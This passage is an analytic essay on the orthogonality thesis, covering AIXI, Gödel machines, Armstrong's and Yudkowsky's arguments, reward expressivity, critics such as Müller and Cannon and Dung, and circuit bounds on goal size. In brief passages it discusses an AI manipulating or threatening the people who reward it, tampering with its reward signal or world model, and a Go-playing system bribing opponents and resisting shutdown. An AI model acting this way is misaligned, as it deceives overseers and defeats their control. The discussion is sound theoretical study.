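AIXItl never improves its own method, so its computation time always includes the factor of 2^l. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Its initial code contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own software and its goal. According to *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history and prospects, the goal can be an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". Part of the code searches for a proof that a rewrite would increase utility and that it wouldn't be better to keep looking for a different one. When the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite. It can even replace the part that searches for proofs.

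The Gödel machine, unlike AIXI, addresses the worry that an agent able to change itself might drop its original goal. The machine evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function, so it would replace a paperclip goal with a different one only if it could prove that the change would lead to more paperclips. But a useful rewrite may have no proof, or none that the machine can find in a reasonable time, and until it finds one, the machine is no more capable than its initial software.

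### Armstrong's designer

Armstrong starts from these designs and tries to extend the argument to agents that could physically exist. For the ideal case, he argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI and its computable variants work with whatever signal they receive. An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, stated this using utility functions and called the thesis "trivially true" in the ideal case, while the published version says only that it seems true.

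He then imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and a goal G, whose task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. The ideal agent would design the most effective limited agent it could. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the thing it designs is not. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that, for some goal G:

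1. no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist
2. a being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one
3. a highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years and huge resources
4. a well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so
5. no alien society could either
6. no course of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce an efficient agent with goal G
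7. no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one

Armstrong says that the last six of the seven claims on the list follow from the first, so a good argument that no efficient algorithm can have goal G would establish all seven. The list helps people notice how much the first claim commits them to, which is useful if they hold it out of habit.

Armstrong thinks the fourth claim conflicts with everything we know about human nature, since people will work hard at almost anything if the reward or threat is large enough. A moral realist can reply that such a society would be pursuing money or survival for its own sake, and G only as a means. Armstrong would not accept this distinction, because he defines goals by behaviour. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions, making ice cream is one of its goals. The society has goal G by that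 definition, but more argument is needed if a final goal must be something the agent pursues for its own sake.

The designer argument also falls short, because it shows that a best physical means to G exists but not that this means is a highly capable agent. The ideal agent picks the best limited agent for G, but even the best one may not be very good. If a chess program may use only a hundred computing steps per move, the best possible program under that limit might still lose to a child. The best device for achieving G also doesn't have to be intelligent. If G is to keep a door shut, the ideal agent might fit a bolt.

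Closing the gap requires a reason to think that abilities which serve one goal could serve G just as well, and Armstrong offers one later in the paper. Suppose engineers could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the Oracle what each option would lead to, then choose the option that was best for G. This design is the four-room planner with a much better prediction step. Someone who accepts that an Oracle is possible but denies that this AI could pursue G just as capably would have to explain why the Oracle's answers would stop being accurate when the AI's goal was to make paperclips.

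### Paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky's argument starts with a planner we know exists, humanity. In the Arbital entry, aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. We would then need to estimate how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and to find a policy that produces many. We would have no special difficulty with either task. We wouldn't forget to grow food, for example, because we would see that starving people make few paperclips. If we can do both tasks well, so can an agent that acts on the results because it wants paperclips, without being paid.

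This avoids the gap in the designer argument, since the reasoners are capable and physically possible from the start. We can also test other goals in the same way. If nobody could make progress towards a goal even for enormous pay, then the difficulty lies in the goal, and according to the entry, an agent with that goal would probably do no better.

But the paid human still wants the money for human reasons. If wanting paperclips for their own sake caused a problem that wanting them for pay does not, the comparison would not reveal it. The entry acknowledges this and says that if an agent found it especially hard to work out how to keep pursuing its goal, or what kind of successor would share it, that would be evidence against the thesis.

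Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the entry, thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that orthogonality probably holds for agents with unlimited computing power. That argument does not cover the efficiency of agents with limited computing power.

### Goals that a sensor can report

Unlike the four-room planner, AIXI can only maximise some function of its inputs. The planner's utility table can refer to rooms because we gave the program a model with rooms in it. AIXI has to find its own model, which could be any program, and nothing in that program need be labelled "paperclip". According to the Arbital entry, it would not be easy to make AIXItl care about creating huge diamonds in the world outside its sensors.

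If the reward comes from a camera that counts paperclips, an AIXI agent might get the most reward by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens. Hutter expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, or interfere with the reward signal directly. He thinks AIXI would probably resist interfering with the signal, because doing so wouldn't help it survive.

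This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some design can have a given goal. But it means AIXI is evidence about goals such as "make the counter show a high number". The evidence about the goal of making actual paperclips comes from the planner, and someone must give the planner a model of the world in which paperclips can be identified.

### Stupid versions of AIXI

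The fixed universal machine in AIXI's formula determines each program's length and therefore its weight. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI, because of a construction that Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

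For any computable policy, however poor, we can define a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter show how to choose a universal machine that gives this world a very high weight. Rewards in their set-up lie between 0 and 1. Suppose we set a threshold of 0.01, so that the agent expects an average reward below 0.01 from any departure, and it expects 0.02 from keeping to the policy. It will then keep to the policy, even if another action would really have given it a reward of 1 at every step. Experience can't correct this, because this world and the normal one produce the same observations as long as the agent follows the policy.

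In one example from "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", an AIXI agent follows a policy that correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence, and it does worse than random guessing. A corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid" proves that an agent built to the AIXI formula can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a standard mathematical measure of intelligence. Like AIXI, the measure depends on the choice of universal machine, and on some machines a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum.

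AIXI is also optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is optimal in this sense, because for any policy there is a world that rewards it and penalizes other policies. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* had already noted that you wouldn't want AIXI to drive your car, since a system that starts with knowledge of roads would do much better on Earth.

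The universal machine in AIXI's formula is a standard for measuring simplicity, and so part of the agent's design, rather than the computer that runs the agent. Changing this standard can turn a good agent into a bad one, but that doesn't conflict with hardware neutrality, because the same physical computer could run limited versions of AIXI based on either standard.

The result weakens Armstrong's description of AIXI as the theoretically best agent, and his ideal designer would be useful only with a sensible standard of simplicity. It doesn't help the moral realist, though, because a dogmatic prior does as much harm to an agent that wants to serve tea as to one that wants to make paperclips. Extra exploration can reduce the problem, but Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventual success must take actions it knows are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

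### Tasks that need memory

Many practical learning systems use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. In one of their examples, which resembles XOR, the agent chooses between two actions in each of two states and must use each action in exactly one state.

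A simple case with two states shows why this fails. Suppose the agent visits each state once, whatever it does. Let the rewards for actions 1 and 2 be p and q in the first state, and s and t in the second. The acceptable policies earn p + t and q + s, and the unacceptable ones earn p + s and q + t. Each pair adds up to p + q + s + t. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, the unacceptable ones must both earn it too, because they have the same total and neither can exceed the maximum. So no choice of rewards makes both acceptable policies optimal without also making the unacceptable ones optimal.

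Abel and colleagues found tasks with no suitable reward in nearly all the settings they tested. Each task was a random set of acceptable policies for a small world, typically with four states and three actions. They also gave an efficient algorithm that, for a given task and world, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

When a reward depends on history, adding memory to the state often makes a Markov reward possible. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the example of a robot that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The robot's position alone doesn't reveal whether it has earned the reward when it reaches the office, but a Markov reward works if the state also includes one bit that records whether the robot has been to the coffee machine. A "reward machine" generalizes this method. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic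 Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to turn a reward that depends on history into an ordinary Markov one.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express, treating a goal as a set of preferences between histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of utility theory, one of which rules out circular preferences like those of the trinket trader. Any goal that satisfies these four can be expressed by a reward, if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far.

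A Markov reward requires a fifth condition. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor that depends only on that step. The coffee task breaks this rule. Going to the office and staying in the corridor are both worth 0 on their own, so the difference is 0. After a visit to the coffee machine, they are worth 1 and 0, so the difference is 1, which cannot be obtained by multiplying 0 by any factor.

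*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds exact conditions for three more families of tasks, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that depend on the agent's attitude to risk.

These results show the limits of Markov rewards, which are one way to specify goals. They do not apply to AIXI, because the world that sends its rewards can take the whole history into account. But people use Markov rewards because, as *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes, they suit dynamic programming, which saves work by calculating the value of each state once and reusing it. In Hutter's formula the state is the complete history, so no state occurs twice and no value can be reused.

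## What published statements of orthogonality exclude

The agent designs in the previous section can be given a very wide range of goals, but not every goal, and the main defenders of the orthogonality thesis never claimed more than that. Other people's summaries often omit their exceptions. For example, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper critical of the thesis, describes it as assuming "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. None of the statements in the table goes that far. They come from Bostrom's 2012 paper, his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Armstrong's 2013 paper, the Arbital entry, and *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

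| Author | Year | Claim | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2012 | More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal | Very complex motives in simple minds; motives that play no part in decisions; minds that want to be stupid |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | The same, without the remark that agents can "freely vary" | The same, but no longer described as "weak" |
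| Armstrong | 2013 | Highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals | Goals of unfeasible complexity; goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence |
| Arbital (Yudkowsky) | Updated 2025 | Weak: some agent pursues any tractable goal. Strong: it needs no extra complexity to do so | Intractable goals; goals that dictate how the agent thinks |
| If Anyone Builds It (Yudkowsky and Soares) | 2025 | Pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it as a means | None listed |

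### Bostrom's "more or less"

Bostrom's first example of an exception is that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motives. A system also arguably has a motive only if the motive affects its decisions. If someone saved a scoring table for tea on the lamp agent's disk but no part of the program ever read it, the agent wouldn't want tea. Connecting a motive to decisions takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Finally, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

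The exclusions based on memory and integration mainly apply to simple minds, so they don't affect the example of a superintelligence that makes paperclips. The exclusion based on a wish to be stupid does apply to intelligent minds, but only over time, since Bostrom's wording allows even a brilliant mind to have that wish briefly.

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility. It doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligent part.

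*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post, compares Bostrom's earlier list of constraints with the version in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom kept his examples but stopped calling the constraints "weak", and wrote instead that some qualifications could be added. The opening of the same chapter, which *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes, reads as a stronger thesis than the one he defends. It omits "more or less" and says that any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, "with some caveats".

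The blog post argues that the qualifications defeat the thesis, because vast numbers of goals are too complex for a given mind and vast numbers of others would undermine themselves. Nearly all possible goals are indeed too long to fit in any given memory. But the worry about a paperclip maximizer concerns a goal that takes only a few words to state, so the complexity of most other goals does not reduce it. The post also accepts a more modest version of the thesis, that goals can vary much more among possible minds than our experience of humans and animals suggests.

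### Armstrong's exceptions and the Gödel goal

Armstrong writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He also excludes goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient or wanting to impress people who want it to be much less efficient.

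Armstrong argues only that highly intelligent agents with a given goal could exist. He thinks lower levels of intelligence need no separate argument, because it is always possible to make an agent stupider. He doesn't try to show that an agent's goals and intelligence can change independently over time.

His oddest example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent proof system that covers basic arithmetic, and whose rules a program could list, leaves some true statement unproved. That statement, called the system's Gödel statement, amounts to "this system contains no proof of this statement".

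Suppose the agent can prove exactly what system 1 can prove, and an upgrade would make it more intelligent by giving it system 2, which proves all of that and more. Its target is the Gödel statement of system 2. System 2 can't prove this statement, so system 1 can't either. If the agent upgrades, the next possible upgrade is to system 3, and the target becomes the Gödel statement of system 3, which the agent can't prove for the same reason. The same happens after every further upgrade.

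But an agent could still have this goal. Armstrong says in a footnote that even a logically impossible goal is a perfectly good one to have. An agent that wanted to disprove a basic rule of classical logic would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. By that standard the Gödel agent is possible too, although greater intelligence never brings it any closer to success. An agent that wants to be less efficient can succeed, but it is then no longer intelligent. Armstrong adds that it's hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent in the first place.

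### Does self-reference break the thesis?

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, another blog post, argues that Armstrong's exception for goals about the agent's own intelligence covers every powerful agent with goals about the physical world. Such an agent is too important a part of the world to leave out of its own predictions, so its model of the world must include itself. The post concludes that the agent's goals therefore refer to its own machinery. The argument does not apply to an agent that only plays chess.

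The post then divides the agent into a world model, a value function that scores states of the world, and a search for actions that score well. If the search is much smarter than the model, it will tamper with the model to make the scores look high. If the model is much smarter than the search, it will feed the search false predictions that the search then acts to make true. The post proposes to prevent the tampering by adding "don't break the world model" to the value function. If every powerful agent needs that clause, then a powerful agent cannot have just any value function.

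Readers replied that an accurate model is useful for almost any difficult goal, so the agent would protect its model as a means and wouldn't need a separate final goal to do so. One thought the post treated the parts of a single agent as rival agents with their own aims. Another pointed out that a model able to deceive the search would need its own accurate picture of the world and a way to choose its lies, which would make it a complete AI inside the first one.

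The best reply was that an agent can reject tampering without an extra clause in its values. Suppose the agent scores each plan by the number of real paperclips its current model predicts. The model predicts that tampering would produce very few, so the agent rejects that plan.

The post also conflates goals that refer to the agent's intelligence with goals whose pursuit affects it. A paperclip maximizer would give the same score to two futures with equal numbers of paperclips, even if it were brilliant in one and dim in the other, because it values intelligence only as a means. An agent that wants to be less efficient would score them differently, and Armstrong's exception covers only this kind of agent.

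The post's suspicion that the exception has vague boundaries is better supported. An agent that wants to impress people who prefer it to be inefficient might act stupid, so it isn't obvious that this goal conflicts with high intelligence. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, includes self-referential contradictions among four challenges to the standard theory of AI goals, and judges the criticisms "far from conclusive".

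### Tractable goals and goals about method

On Arbital, Yudkowsky accounts for unachievable goals by claiming only that agents are "as tractable as their goals". An agent that wanted the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, for example, would fail because that is impossible. The same applies to goals that are consistent but far too hard to compute. The weak form of the thesis is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient.

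Yudkowsky also excludes goals that require a particular way of thinking, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. A utility function over outcomes can't express such a goal, because under it two factories with the same output might get different scores depending on what their managers were thinking.

In the comments, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how efficient a paperclip maximizer must be for the thesis to hold. Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources, and about equally advanced in technology. Christiano had assumed that the efficiency had to approach 100% as systems became more sophisticated. Even if 50% was enough, he thought the thesis was very likely but that 99% confidence in it was much too high. He added that the thesis must also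 hold for goals other than paperclips, and that he could more easily imagine it failing for human values. That would be bad news, because agents with our values would be at a disadvantage.

The 2025 wording from If Anyone Builds It compares pursuing a goal as a means to something else with pursuing it for its own sake. One person might learn carpentry because they need a table, and another because they enjoy it. Hopeless goals are not counterexamples to this version, because they are hopeless either way. But "almost never" and "that much" allow exceptions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't describe, so this claim is weaker than Arbital's strong form, which allows no extra difficulty.

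### Agents that trade their goals away

An agent may also have a good reason to give up a goal that it could have kept. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice foresees that once she has treated it well, it will gain nothing by giving her the reward, so she treats it badly. If the AI could visibly rewrite its utility function so that it hated to break promises, Alice would trust it, and it would do better even by the standard of its old goal.

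Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives a more extreme case. A powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer, reads its code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip the captor comes across if it refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

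Miller and colleagues expect such changes only when other agents can at least partly observe the AI's goals and the AI cares how they treat it. An AI far more powerful than everyone else could keep its goal. If many AIs were equally matched rivals, they might end up with almost identical utility functions, because any that kept their original goals would lose.

Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently from Arbital. Their strong thesis is that more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in every environment, and their weak thesis is that each pair is compatible in some environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong thesis. They later added "Strong" to the paper's title and wrote in the abstract that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about AI risk. The counterexamples don't refute Armstrong's version either, because an agent that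 trades its goal away must have had it first.

### Thin and thick intelligence

Bostrom and Armstrong say explicitly that by intelligence they mean skill at achieving goals. If intelligence is defined more broadly, the orthogonality thesis can become false by definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that we could count the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, and build AI systems that can dissent from the goals people give them. An agent that never questioned its goal of making paperclips would then count as less intelligent, even though it would be just as good at making them.

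*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects on more factual grounds that evolved intelligence is full of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, and Bostrom expected evolved aliens to have motives related to food, injury and offspring. But he denied that an artificial mind must have them, and a fact about how evolution produces minds doesn't show that he was wrong.

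The thin sense also lets Bostrom avoid relying on Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might still have stronger desires that override them. A very intelligent agent might also never acquire those beliefs, or might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis in the thin sense, where "intelligence" means only skill at reaching a given goal, but argue that this version can't serve its main purpose of supporting the case for AI risk. They reconstruct that case as an argument with two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that it is invalid because the first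 premise uses "superintelligent" to mean far better than humans in virtually every domain, while the second uses "intelligence" in the thin sense.

Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine that surpassed us in every domain should be able to do so too. A machine with only instrumental skill might never consider anything beyond its task, just as a chess program evaluates only positions on the board. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI would have to think like the general to threaten humanity, and they see no reason why such an AI couldn't question its own goal.

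Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent Go player. Supporters of the risk argument expect it to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent and that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström replies that the machine could consider any thought that we can, but needn't conclude that it is true. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the machine would accept that killing all humans has negative utility depends on what "utility" means. If it means games of Go won, the thought is false when the killing doesn't change the number of wins. If it means something independent of the machine's goal, such as the world's total pleasure minus its suffering, the machine could agree that the thought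 is true and carry on, because it cares only about Go.

He admits that this reply would fail if any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover objective moral truths and be compelled to act on them, as some moral realists expect. He also admits that his defence is a little circular, since it assumes that a stable paperclip goal is possible.

Müller and Cannon's evidence is not enough to support their argument. Humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, but this shows only that some minds work that way. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some other capable mind could reflect and keep its goal. Still, they are right that defining "intelligence" as planning skill can't establish that a machine better than us at everything could have terrible goals, and that this claim needs a separate argument.

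### Dung on moral understanding

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* supplies part of that argument by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might give better answers than any human about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about the answers. Like the Gödel machine, a paperclip maximizer would normally have no motive to change its goal.

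Humans do change their goals, and Dung offers two explanations. One is that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because a hunger striker still feels hungry but hunger no longer determines what the striker does, whereas a paperclip maximizer's final goal determines everything it does. Dung's better explanation is that AI systems are very different from us, so their goals and intelligence might be independent even if ours aren't.

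He then considers a version of moral internalism on which sincere moral judgments always motivate whoever makes them. If moral facts are also knowable, this seems to guarantee that a superintelligence would be moral. Both views have support. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

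Dung answers with the example of an amoralist, perhaps a professor of moral philosophy, who argues brilliantly about right and wrong but feels no pull to act on it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. They would say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, so their view doesn't rule out such a machine.

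Dung argues that undermining the thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Reinforcement learning provides some evidence against such a need. Engineers can train systems to do very well on more or less any reward function, including pointless ones, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely to collect points. But Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

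### From possible to probable

A common complaint, similar to Geraschenko's, is that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility but then rely on it as a claim about probability. They show that a capable AI could have almost any goal, then reason as if its goal were chosen at random from all possible goals, very few of which are good for humans. The name adds to the confusion, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

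Suppose engineers could build a capable agent with any of a thousand goals, but 99% of the agents they actually built wanted to be helpful. The orthogonality thesis would be true of all thousand goals, and it would be equally true if 99% of the agents wanted power instead.

Intelligence and goals could therefore be connected in important ways without contradicting the thesis. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence. If so, superintelligent systems might usually be moral, even though immoral ones would be possible. Dung replies that being able to reason about morality wouldn't make a system care about it.

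The complaint is unfair to the more careful statements. Bostrom's footnote limits his claim to logical possibility, and the 2025 supplement says that the thesis has no bearing on how easy it is to create an AI with a given goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that current methods can produce a huge variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. But they present this as a claim about practice, so it needs evidence about how developers train AI systems, which the orthogonality thesis does not provide.

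Armstrong's wording is easier to misread. He argues that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals of agents we could actually build. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The earlier draft also had a "Bayesian" version, about what we could build as far as anyone yet knew. Armstrong expected this version to have "pretty much collapsed" by the time the first AIs were about to be built, because people would have learned which goals their designs were likely to produce.

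One reader of the draft suggested that an agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that this ability might lead every agent to the same goal. Armstrong answered that he meant to show this was very unlikely, not impossible. The reader said the paper had barely changed their estimate, which is understandable because most of its arguments are about what could exist, not what is likely. In the published paper, Armstrong says the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. That warning requires only that intelligent agents with bad goals be possible.

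### Exceptions that no computer removes

Some of these exceptions would not apply to an ideal universal machine with unlimited memory and time. It could store any goal that has a finite description and finish any computation that a program can finish.

Universality cannot remove the other exclusions. A program that can prove only what a consistent system proves will fail at the Gödel goal on any machine, and no computer can make a number both even and odd. Extra memory wouldn't keep an agent intelligent if it wanted to be stupid. If a goal specifies the agent's reasons as well as its results, moving the same program to another chip can't satisfy it. An AI that rewrites its goal to win Alice's trust would have the same reason to do so on any hardware.

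## Goals too large to store

Almost every computable goal is too large for any physical machine to store. This is consistent with universality, because the claim that hardware does not constrain an AI's goals applies only to programs that fit in memory.

Suppose the agent with two lamps now has 300, and its goal is a list of the patterns of lit and unlit lamps that count as success. Every such goal is computable, because a program could look up each pattern in a finite table. But almost none of these goals could be stored in a machine built from all the matter in the observable universe.

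### Counting circuits

A set of n lamps has 2^n patterns. A goal marks each pattern as a success or a failure, so there are 2^(2^n) goals. Two lamps give 4 patterns and 16 goals, and five NAND gates are enough to compute any of them. Five lamps give 32 patterns and about 4.3 billion goals.

In a circuit of s NAND gates where the last gate gives the output, each gate has two input wires, and each wire can start at any of the n lamps or s gates. There are therefore at most (s + n)^(2s) ways to wire the circuit. Many of these are useless, for example because a gate feeds itself, so the number of working circuits is lower. With five lamps and four gates, each of the eight wires has nine possible starting points, which gives 9^8, or about 43 million, wirings. Each circuit computes only one function, so four-gate circuits cover at most about 1% of the five-lamp goals.

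For circuits of s gates to cover every goal, (s + n)^(2s) must be at least 2 to the power 2^n. Taking logarithms, 2s × log2(s + n) must be at least 2^n. For circuits of the relevant size, the logarithm is a little less than n, so s must be at least about 2^n / 2n. This count includes each circuit once for every way of numbering its gates. In *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, Beame (2008) corrects for this, which roughly doubles the bound to 2^n / n. Circuits much smaller than that cover only a tiny share of the goals, so the bound applies to most goals, not just those that need the largest circuits.

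Claude Shannon introduced this argument in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). *Separating Circuits* (2021) presents it alongside Oleg Lupanov's later theorem that every function has a circuit only slightly larger than 2^n / n. A typical goal therefore needs a circuit almost as large as the one the hardest goal needs.

For n = 300 lamps, 2^n / n is about 7 × 10^87 gates. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a builder would have to make nearly 70 million gates from each atom. The number of gates first exceeds the number of atoms at 274 lamps.

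The bound applies even to an agent with no separate scoring circuit. Suppose the agent must choose between a given pattern and a coin toss that leads to either a known success or a known failure. A competent agent takes the pattern if it counts as a success, and the coin toss otherwise. Its choices therefore show whether each pattern is a success, so the agent as a whole computes the function and needs at least the number of gates set by the bound.

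Storing a rough version of the goal doesn't help much either. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) points out that Shannon's argument extends to circuits that only approximate a function. Random guessing gets half the patterns right, but for most goals over 300 lamps, a circuit that got even 51% right would need more than 10^84 gates. A quantum computer wouldn't help. *Quantum Analog of Shannon's Lower Bound Theorem* (2023) proves that almost all functions also need on the order of 2^n / n gates in a quantum circuit.

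### Programs and strings

A real computer reuses its gates, so a small chip that runs for a long time can do the work of a very large circuit. The limit is then the length of the program.

We can write a goal as a string with one bit for each pattern, 1 for success and 0 for failure. For 300 lamps the string has 2^300 bits, or about 2 × 10^90. A program that computes the goal is a description of this string, but there are too few short programs to describe every string. There are 2^L strings of L bits, but fewer than 2^(L − c) programs shorter than L − c bits. So fewer than one string in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever the length of the string.

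A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory reaches its limit well below 274 lamps. It can hold a typical goal over 36 lamps but not one over 38. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) interprets Shannon's bound the same way. Writing down a circuit of 2^n / n gates takes about as many bits as the function's table, so the circuit provides essentially no compression.

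If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, some goals can't be computed even with unlimited memory. Programs are finite strings, so we can list all those that give every outcome a utility of 0 or 1, shortest first. We can number the outcomes too, and then define a utility function that gives outcome 1 the opposite of what the first program gives it, outcome 2 the opposite of what the second program gives it, and so on. This function differs from each program on the list for at least one outcome, so no program computes it.

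In mathematical terms, programs are countable and these utility functions are not. Allowing any real number as a utility only adds more functions. Someone who argues from universality can set this result aside, because they claim only that a machine could have any *computable* goal. But they still have to answer the example of the 300 lamps, where every goal is computable.

### Goals that people can name

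A defender of orthogonality can reply that the goals people name are highly compressible. Suppose the agent cares only about how many of the 300 lamps are lit. Its goal is then a list of which totals from 0 to 300 count as success, which can be specified in 301 bits. Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, calls such functions symmetric. Only 2^(n+1) of the 2^(2^n) functions of n bits are symmetric.

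The paperclip goal also depends on a count, but the program needs a test for what to count. The words "make as many paperclips as possible" take up 280 bits at eight bits per character, but they rely on a reader who knows what a paperclip is. A program would have to spell this out and settle odd cases. In a comment on Arbital, Geraschenko asked whether a paperclip maximizer might take liberties with the definition once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. Even a thousand pages on such questions, at 3,000 characters a page, would take up 24 million bits, or about 0.02% of the laptop's memory.

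Human values are harder to write down. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand or makes paperclips than one with human-like values. But if a person's brain determines what that person values, the size of the brain limits how much information is needed to specify those values. A brain has something like 10^14 connections between nerve cells. At ten bits per connection, describing them would take 10^15 bits, the memory of about 8,000 such laptops. Much of that description would concern things other than values, such as walking and recognising faces. Separate descriptions for eight billion people would take less than 10^25 bits. So human values are probably small enough to store, although nobody knows how to separate them from the rest of the description or how far they could be compressed.

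Mathematicians have found the same contrast between typical functions and those that people can name. Almost all functions need enormous circuits, but Jukna wrote in 2012 that nobody could yet prove that the circuits for any specific function of interest must grow faster than linearly with n, the number of inputs. Umans, in *Circuit Lower Bounds*, gives 4.5n gates as the best known lower bound for a large class of important problems, which is 1,350 gates for 300 inputs. However, a function with a short description can still need a circuit too large to build, such as "the first function, in alphabetical order of their tables, that no circuit of 10^80 gates can compute."

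The reply works for paperclips and probably for human values, but "more or less any final goal" can't then mean most goals counted individually, because the thesis fails for nearly all of them. The thesis needs a restriction, such as Armstrong's requirement that goals be "of feasible complexity".

### Adding up the code

Even when a goal fits easily, we can ask how much it adds to the agent. One way to make Arbital's strong form of orthogonality precise is to read it as an equation:

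```
code length of agent = code length of intelligence + code length of goal + a constant
```

Each code length is a description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that performs the task. The constant covers the code that connects the two parts and is the same for every goal.

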